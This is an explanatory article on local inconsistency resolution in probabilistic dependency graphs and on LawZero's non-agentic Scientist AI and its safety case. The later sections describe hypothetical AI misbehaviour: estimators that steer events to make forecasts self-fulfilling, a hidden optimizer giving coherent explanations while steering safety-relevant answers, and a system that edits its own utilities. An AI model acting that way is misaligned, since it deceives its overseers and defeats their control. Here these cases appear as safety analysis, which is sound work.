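Expectation-maximization (EM) fits a model when some of the relevant data are missing. Its PDG has an observation x, a model p(X, Z) that includes a hidden variable Z, and a guess q(Z) that carries unlimited confidence. The inconsistency is

D( q(Z) ‖ p(Z|x) ) − ln p(x)

which is the negative of the ELBO. One focus gives full control of q, and the best q is the model's own distribution for Z given x. This is the expectation step. The other focus gives full control of p and fits the model to the observation and the current guess, which is the maximization step. Two LIR steps make one round of EM.

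The two-code example from the variational autoencoder, where the decoder produces x with probability .8 from the first code and .2 from the second, shows the numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, let only the guess and the prior over codes change:

| Step | What changes | Probability of the first code | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | .5 in the guess and the prior | .916 |
| 1 | Guess | .8 in the guess | .693 |
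| 2 | Prior | .8 in the prior | .500 |
| 3 | Guess | .94 in the guess | .386 |

Both foci attend to the whole graph, so for a fixed observation no step can raise the total inconsistency. They differ only in what they control. Radford Neal and Geoffrey Hinton had already explained EM in much the same way in 1998.

LIR also reproduces belief propagation. Each message between neighbouring parts of a factor graph becomes an arc, and each focus recalculates one message from its neighbours. This requires γ = 1 and a structural weight of zero on the message being recalculated.

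For a transformer layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, the arcs are Gaussian guesses. Each input word i provides a vector vᵢ as a guess for each output position. The output that minimizes the sum of weighted squared distances to these vectors is their weighted average. For example, if the guesses are the numbers 0 and 10, with weights 3 and 1, the output is 2.5. If the modeller sets the weights to the exponentials that transformers use, the result is the standard self-attention formula. Samiei and colleagues don't know whether training the layer's matrices by LIR is equivalent to the usual training.

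Generative adversarial networks (GANs) require a negative weight. A generator makes fake images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or fake. In the PDG, a fair coin flip determines which kind of image appears, the discriminator is an arc from the image to the coin, and another arc gives the coin 50/50 odds whatever the image shows. To obtain the standard loss, the generator's focus has to give the discriminator's arc a weight of −1, which rewards disagreement with that arc. The paper also gives the 50/50 arc a weight of −1 during the discriminator's turn. This only adds an amount the discriminator can't affect, so a weight of zero would produce the same updates.

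The generator needs the negative weight. If it attends only to the 50/50 arc, the inconsistency is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated images, and calculating that from samples requires a perfect discriminator. But the monotonicity lemma doesn't hold for negative weights, and the score can fall below zero, so it no longer measures inconsistency in the original sense.

### Explanation or redescription?

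A suitable graph can represent any nonnegative loss as an inconsistency, so LIR can reproduce gradient descent on any such loss. By alternating foci, it can also reproduce alternating descent on several losses. We therefore learn little about an algorithm just from knowing that it is an instance of LIR.

LIR explains EM and the classifier fairly well, but it mostly redescribes the transformer layer and GANs, where the modeller has to put in more by hand. For EM and the classifier, the graph holds only beliefs that were already part of the problem, and useful facts follow from it, such as the steady improvement of EM. For the transformer layer, the modeller assumes the exponential weights, which are most of what makes self-attention distinctive. For GANs, the modeller chooses a negative weight because it yields the known loss.

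Suggesting something that people weren't already doing is a harder test for the framework. The framework's only example so far is the new loss for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a reward.

### A modified loss for GFlowNets

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. If the only two possible objects have rewards of 1 and 3, it should produce them 25% and 75% of the time. The most popular training method, trajectory balance, looks at the whole sequence of steps τ that leads to an object x. A forward policy gives a probability P_F(τ) of taking those steps, a backward policy gives a probability P_B(τ|x) of retracing them from x, and Z is an estimate of the total reward. Training has succeeded when

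Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ|x)

for every sequence, where R(x) is the reward. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, averaged over sampled sequences.

In the PDG, the two policies are arcs between a state and the next one, and one step of the sequence is drawn at random. The attention on each policy is its surprisal at the whole sequence minus the other policy's surprisal, so one of the weights is negative whenever the policies disagree. The resulting inconsistency is the trajectory-balance loss with each sequence's term divided by its number of steps. If every step adds .1 to the logarithm of the ratio, a sequence of 50 steps counts 25 times as much as a sequence of 10 steps under the original loss, and 5 times as much under the modified loss.

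LIR does not strictly predict this change. In the conference slides for *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, Richardson, Samiei and colleagues point out that multiplying the attention by the sequence length gives back the original loss. The framework allows both losses, and the argument for the modified one is its simpler attention rule. The paper's appendix also gives an argument for dividing by length that needs no PDG, which is that long sequences would otherwise dominate training.

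Samiei and colleagues tested the change in four versions of HyperGrid, an artificial environment where the network moves through a four-dimensional grid with 24 positions on each side. They also tested the same division in a related loss, log-partition variance (LPV), which doesn't require a separate estimate of Z. For each loss and environment they ran 50 tuning trials, then trained the three best settings with five random seeds each, for a total of 240 training runs. The table gives the median distance between the learned and correct distributions for the best setting, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For LPV, it also gives the median gradient-clipping threshold (the limit on the size of a gradient) among the ten best tuning trials.

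| Environment | Distance, trajectory balance → modified | Distance, LPV → modified | Clipping threshold, LPV → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .438 → .438 | .440 → .439 | .025 → .23 |
| Cosine | .449 → .448 | .448 → .448 | .10 → .045 |
| Multiplicative Coprime | .137 → .137 | .134 → .138 | .013 → .84 |
| Bitwise XOR | 1.74 → 1.23 | 1.49 → 1.24 | .033 → 1.19 |

The modified losses ended clearly closer to the correct distribution only on Bitwise XOR, where every method remained far from it. In three of the four environments, the modified LPV loss worked best with a clipping threshold about 10 to 65 times the original, which suggests that it tolerates large gradients better. Its results on the original environment also varied far less between seeds.

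Samiei and colleagues report that the modified losses generally converged faster early in training, but their figures for the best settings are more mixed. They measured how much of the training passed before the loss came within twice its final value. By this measure, modified LPV was faster in three environments, but modified trajectory balance was slower in all four. This measure is poor for comparing losses, because a run that ends with a high loss has an easier target. On the conference poster for *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, Richardson, Samiei and colleagues state without qualification that the modified version performs better. The evidence supports the more modest claim that the change helped in one hard environment, made LPV easier to tune in most environments, and did little harm elsewhere.

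### Testing where to look

In a separate experiment, Samiei and colleagues compared ways of choosing the attention mask. They generated four small PDGs, with 4 to 7 variables and 3 to 6 arcs, and filled them with conflicting random tables. With uniform focus, the mask covered every arc. With partial focus, it covered a random half of them at each step, and with hub focus, it covered all the arcs touching one randomly chosen variable. Every table could change throughout. The main text also names a fourth strategy, with random smooth weights, but the appendix reports only these three.

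After 20 steps, the researchers measured how much of the total inconsistency had been removed. They also measured distortion, because a program could remove all conflict by making every table uniform. Distortion here is the total variation distance between the best-fitting distributions before and after, or the largest change in the probability of any event.

| Focus | Average inconsistency resolved | Average distortion | Distortion divided by share resolved |
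|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.23% | .3908 | .394 |
| Partial | 72.19% | .2627 | .364 |
| Hub | 99.37% | .3186 | .321 |

The paper's discussion of distortion does not match these averages. It says hub focus distorts more than the alternatives, especially in the larger graphs, but uniform focus has the highest average. It also says partial focus causes more distortion for the amount of conflict it resolves, which is true compared with hub focus but not with uniform focus.

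On average, hub focus did best, resolving as much as uniform focus with less distortion. It probably beat partial focus because conflicting tables often share a variable, so looking at everything around one variable tends to include both sides of a conflict, while a random half can easily omit one. But four tiny graphs are weak evidence, and computing the full inconsistency is easy at this size. The experiment doesn't test LIR on the large graphs that were the reason for working locally.

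### Convexity and convergence

Nobody has proved in general that LIR converges. Even a single step with unlimited control may not find the best setting of the parameters. Samiei and colleagues prove that the inconsistency is convex when the adjustable tables are unconditional, under mild conditions on their parameters and on the weights. Convexity can fail for conditional tables, which include nearly every neural network, but Samiei and colleagues conjecture that a step with unlimited control still reaches the minimum. It is not known whether the inconsistency is at least quasi-convex in a conditional distribution, meaning that on a straight line between two settings it never exceeds the higher of its two endpoint values. This would rule out separate valleys.

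Solving every step perfectly does not guarantee that LIR minimizes the total inconsistency either. In the three-source example, suppose the second source is fixed at .5 and the third at .9, and LIR compares the first source with each of them in turn, with unlimited control of the first each time. The first source then jumps between .5 and .9 forever, and the total inconsistency alternates between .314 and .280. A single step that attended to all three sources would move the first to .75 and reduce the total to .223. If LIR keeps alternating but takes very small steps, the first source settles near .72, where the total is .224.

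Convergence therefore depends on how the foci overlap and how large the steps are. In 2023 Richardson asked what assumptions would guarantee that LIR reduces the overall inconsistency, and the 2026 paper doesn't answer this. It also leaves open whether a program could learn where to focus. Currently the user has to supply the rule for choosing the focus.

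## LawZero, non-agentic AI and whether minimizing inconsistency is safe

LawZero is a Montréal nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2026 LIR paper, launched it in June 2025 (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). Richardson is a senior machine-learning research scientist there and a postdoctoral fellow under Bengio at the Université de Montréal, according to his profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme (*Oliver Richardson (Oli)*). The profile expresses the hope that the theory of inconsistency will lead to powerful AI systems that are safer because they "do not meaningfully have goals or desires".

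That is also the aim of LawZero's main project, the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would understand, explain and predict without goals of its own. It is less clear whether PDGs are related to LawZero's plans for building it. The LIR paper lists LawZero as an affiliation for Richardson and Bengio, but LawZero's research page lists no paper on PDGs or LIR. It lists three papers, all with Richardson as an author, on the risks of AI agents, language models' ability to detect tampering with their internal activations, and the design of the Scientist AI.

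### The Scientist AI and the three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical overview of the design. It describes agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system: a scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. The plan is to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two, on the theory that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the danger.

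*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the three pillars a good way to characterize risky systems, but adds that enough intelligence can lead to the other two, affordances and goals. This worry is stronger for affordances than for goals. If people act on a system's predictions, the system affects the world even if it can only output probabilities. But that doesn't mean the system prefers one effect to another, and most of the design is an attempt to prevent such a preference from forming.

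As a first precaution, LawZero would rewrite each claim in the training data as a record of who made it, a step it calls contextualization. People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so a model that learns to imitate their text may also learn to pursue goals. After contextualization, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." The system would learn from the true statement, treat the original claim as a hypothesis and estimate its probability. It would then read a million web pages by people who claim the Earth is flat as evidence about those people rather than about the shape of the Earth.

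The system has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because a misleading argument from the generator does little harm if the estimator evaluates it correctly.

The second precaution, consequence invariance, is that no training signal may depend on what the estimator's answers cause in the world. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its actions. The precaution also has to cover forecasts that affect what they predict, such as a prediction of a bank failure that starts a run on the bank. An estimator rewarded for accuracy after the fact could learn to choose predictions that make themselves come true. During training, LawZero would instead ask what would happen if the estimator gave a particular answer, regardless of the answer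 it would actually give. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

### The formal safety case

LawZero released a formal version of the argument in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define the estimator's target as the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by conditioning a broad prior over causal models of the world on a fixed, contextualized dataset. They call an estimator honest if it approximates these probabilities without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest estimator can still be wrong if its data are poor or its computing power is limited.

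A separate guardrail uses the estimator's own predictions of harm to decide whether to release an answer. An estimator counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous estimator ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous estimators at any level of loss when estimators are randomly initialized. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share at any level. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

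The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. The argument for a small C is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards an estimator for causing harm and so could favour dangerous ones only by accident. R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of estimators made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

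They call this number illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. The errors would probably be far from independent, because the same network makes all 10,000 judgments, and one learned tendency to underrate psychological harm could cause thousands of mistakes. They allow for something like this in the appendix, where they concede that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes. Nobody can currently compute C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous estimators, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

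Consequence invariance also leaves gaps even when it holds exactly. The formal definition requires an estimator to treat possible futures alike if they are indistinguishable under the prior. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and forecasts influence which way it goes. An invariant estimator can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it can steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

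*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the safety case, concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The theorem doesn't establish this, because C and R remain unmeasured and a cautious guardrail will withhold some useful answers. The announcement is clearer about the scope of the argument, which covers hidden goals in the estimator but not human misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the estimator.

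### Where inconsistency comes in

Early on, the safety case describes training as "driven by the removal of epistemic inconsistencies" and cites Richardson's 2022 paper on loss functions and his doctoral thesis. But it never builds a PDG or uses LIR. It requires only a loss that is zero when the estimator matches the posterior and positive otherwise, which many losses unrelated to PDGs could satisfy.

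The two projects are connected in a few other ways. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a richer account of causality eventually, and they cite the 2024 work on independent mechanisms as one possible source. They also want the loss to penalize explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other, which is the kind of conflict a PDG measures. For now, though, PDGs and the Scientist AI are linked mainly by shared people, shared aims and a general idea about training. Evidence that the Scientist AI is safe would therefore not show that LIR is safe, and the Scientist AI could still succeed if LIR turned out to be flawed.

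### The safety claim for LIR

Samiei and colleagues suggest in the conclusion of their 2026 paper that further work on LIR could lead to AI that is more interpretable and potentially safer. Such a system's behavior would depend on how it resolved conflicts between beliefs that people can read and change, rather than on a single fixed goal.

In a small PDG, people can read each table and see its source. They can also see where the conflict is, because each arc adds its own term to the inconsistency. A programmer who distrusts a belief can lower its weight or delete its arc.

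These advantages shrink as the arcs get more complicated. If an arc is a neural network with billions of parameters, drawing it as one arrow shows its role but not its contents. The paper's experiments measured how well GFlowNets learned and how much conflict LIR removed from four tiny graphs. None tested whether people could understand a system's beliefs or predict its behaviour, or whether it was safer than another system.

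The claim that LIR avoids pursuing a fixed goal is easier to check, because the same paper shows how to give it one.

### A PDG that makes decisions

The paper's last application of LIR is a decision problem. The PDG contains a belief p(S) about the state of the world, a rule for how the state and an action determine the outcome, and a utility u for each outcome. Nothing in the graph yet favours high utility over low, so the modeller adds this preference with the construction that can turn any cost into an inconsistency. The construction includes a variable that is certainly true, and here its arc gives that variable probability k · eᵘ of being true, where k is small enough to keep the result below 1. The lower an outcome's utility, the more it conflicts with the certainty that the variable is true. Samiei and colleagues call this a soft constraint and compare it to an optimistic part of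 the mind, "Faith", that disbelieves bad outcomes.

The system controls only its action, and it picks the action with the lowest inconsistency. Samiei and colleagues prove that its choice depends on two confidences, β_p for the belief about the world and β_b for the soft constraint. If β_p is infinite and β_b is finite, the system maximizes expected utility, the standard rule of decision theory. If β_b is infinite and β_p is finite, it picks whichever action could lead to the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

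Suppose a system must choose between a certain utility of 5 and a gamble that gives a utility of 10 with probability .4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is 4, so an expected-utility maximizer takes the certain 5. A fully optimistic system takes the gamble, because its best outcome, 10, is more than 5.

To find where the choice switches, set γ to 0 and let the state of the world settle whether the gamble would win, so that the outcome involves no further chance. For a given action, a candidate distribution μ then has the score

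β_p · D( μ(S) ‖ p(S) ) − β_b · (expected utility under μ) + β_b · ln(1/k)

The last term is the same for both actions. Writing r for β_b/β_p and minimizing over μ gives

inconsistency = β_b · ln(1/k) − β_p · ln Σₛ p(s) · e^(r·u(s))

so the system picks the action with the larger sum. The sure 5 gives e^(5r), and the gamble gives .4 · e^(10r) + .6. With x = e^(5r), the two are equal when

.4x² − x + .6 = 0

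The solutions are x = 1 and x = 1.5. At x = 1, r is zero and the soft constraint has no weight, so the system switches at x = 1.5, where r = ln(1.5)/5, or about .081. It takes the sure 5 below this ratio and the gamble above it.

| β_b/β_p | Sure amount the system values as much as the gamble | Probability of winning in the best-fitting distribution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4.00 | .40 | Sure 5 |
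| .05 | 4.61 | .52 | Sure 5 |
| .081 | 5.00 | .60 | Either |
| .2 | 6.34 | .83 | Gamble |
| 1 | 9.08 | Over .999 | Gamble |

The third column shows why the choice changes. When β_p is finite, the best-fitting distribution can reduce the conflict by giving a win a higher probability than p does, and a heavier soft constraint raises that probability further.

Economists would call this rule risk-seeking, and it is extreme even at settings that look ordinary. With both confidences at 1, the paper's default weight, the system would value a one-in-a-million chance of 20 at about 6.2 and prefer it to a sure 5. The switching point also depends on the units. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, it would fall to .0081, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would choose as before. So someone who wants a cautious system has to get the confidences right, as well as put a sensible belief and a sensible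 utility in the graph.

### The same objective can give a predictor or an agent

Deleting the soft constraint from this graph removes the agent. The remaining beliefs have zero inconsistency whichever action the system takes, so LIR doesn't favor either one. The graph now only predicts that the gamble would win with probability .4. If the soft constraint stays but a person chooses the action, the system isn't an agent, but its predictions get worse. With β_b/β_p at .05, it would predict a .52 chance of winning, instead of .4, if the person took the gamble.

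The goal in this example is easy to find because it has its own arc, but an ordinary belief can also work as a goal. Suppose one arc of a PDG assigns probability .9 to a room being warm, with a confidence of 1. Another arc, with unlimited confidence, gives a probability of .9 if the heater is on and .2 if it is off. The inconsistency is zero with the heater on and 1.36 nats with it off. If the heater is off and the system controls only the belief about the room, it lowers the .9 to .2, as a good forecaster should. If it controls only the heater, it turns the heater on. Both systems have the same graph and objective, and nobody specified a utility for either.

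Whether a system that minimizes inconsistency acts as an agent depends on what the graph contains and what the system controls. The Scientist AI's designers have to rule out the heater case, since an estimator that can influence events could make its predictions come true instead of correcting them. To prevent this, they block any training signal that passes through the effects of a prediction. LIR has no such rule, but a programmer could add one by setting the attention and control masks so that the system never adjusts an output in order to change the world it describes. The safety would then come from that restriction rather than from minimizing inconsistency.

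### Changing preferences and wishful thinking

Changing the action is one of three ways to resolve the conflict in the decision problem. The system could also change its preferences until any outcome satisfied them, which Samiei and colleagues call "a more zen perspective". They quote the Serenity Prayer, which asks for courage to change some things, serenity to accept others, and the insight to know which is which. In LIR, that insight amounts to choosing the right control mask. Changing preferences in this way could be a serious defect in an AI system. A program meant to win 10 for its owner, but able to edit its own utilities, might remove the conflict by valuing a loss as highly as a win.

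The third way is wishful thinking, in which the system changes its belief about the world. If it controls p, it can take the gamble and raise the stated probability of winning from .4 to .9. This lowers the inconsistency immediately, but if the gamble then loses, the surprisal is 2.303 nats instead of .511. Samiei and colleagues argue that wishful thinking is ineffective because it may lead to more inconsistency later. But a step of LIR lowers only the inconsistency of the present graph, so a future loss has no effect on the step unless the modeller adds arcs to represent the future. The decision not to let the system control p is what prevents wishful thinking here.

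Beliefs can also be consistent and false without wishful thinking. If LIR controls both the source at .9 and the source at .5, it can eliminate the conflict by moving both to .75, even if the event happens 20% of the time. Adding a reliable dataset with a frequency of .2 and unlimited confidence, over which LIR has no control, would fix this, because the sources could then agree with the data only at .2. Minimizing inconsistency moves beliefs towards the truth when the graph contains accurate information that the system can't change.

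Such anchors are harder to find for questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a plan will cause harm. A dataset may also contain falsehoods, and giving it unlimited confidence would force everything else to agree with them. Contextualization helps, because "Ptolemy wrote this" is much safer to treat as certain than what Ptolemy wrote. But the system must still infer which claims are true, and a set of wrong answers can fit together well. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden optimizer inside the estimator could, in principle, give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such estimators should be rare, but this argument again relies on C and R.

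### Reception

Most outside discussion is about the Scientist AI, not PDGs. The LessWrong post also praises the short-term idea of a model that anticipates what could go wrong with a request, but calls the larger plan "not doable". Rob Wiblin, introducing his podcast interview with Bengio, says critics doubt that the approach would be technically sound in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Wiblin also says Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published safety case does not cover such agents.

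Safety researchers have said much less about PDGs. Richardson presented the work at ILIAD, an AI alignment theory conference, in July 2024, under the title "The Pursuit of Epistemic Consistency as a 'Universal' Objective". In a short online forum exchange, one person called four of the papers potentially very exciting, but disclosed being an old friend of Richardson's and not having read them thoroughly. Another said the ILIAD talk was a favourite from the conference. Neither person assessed whether minimizing inconsistency would make AI safer.
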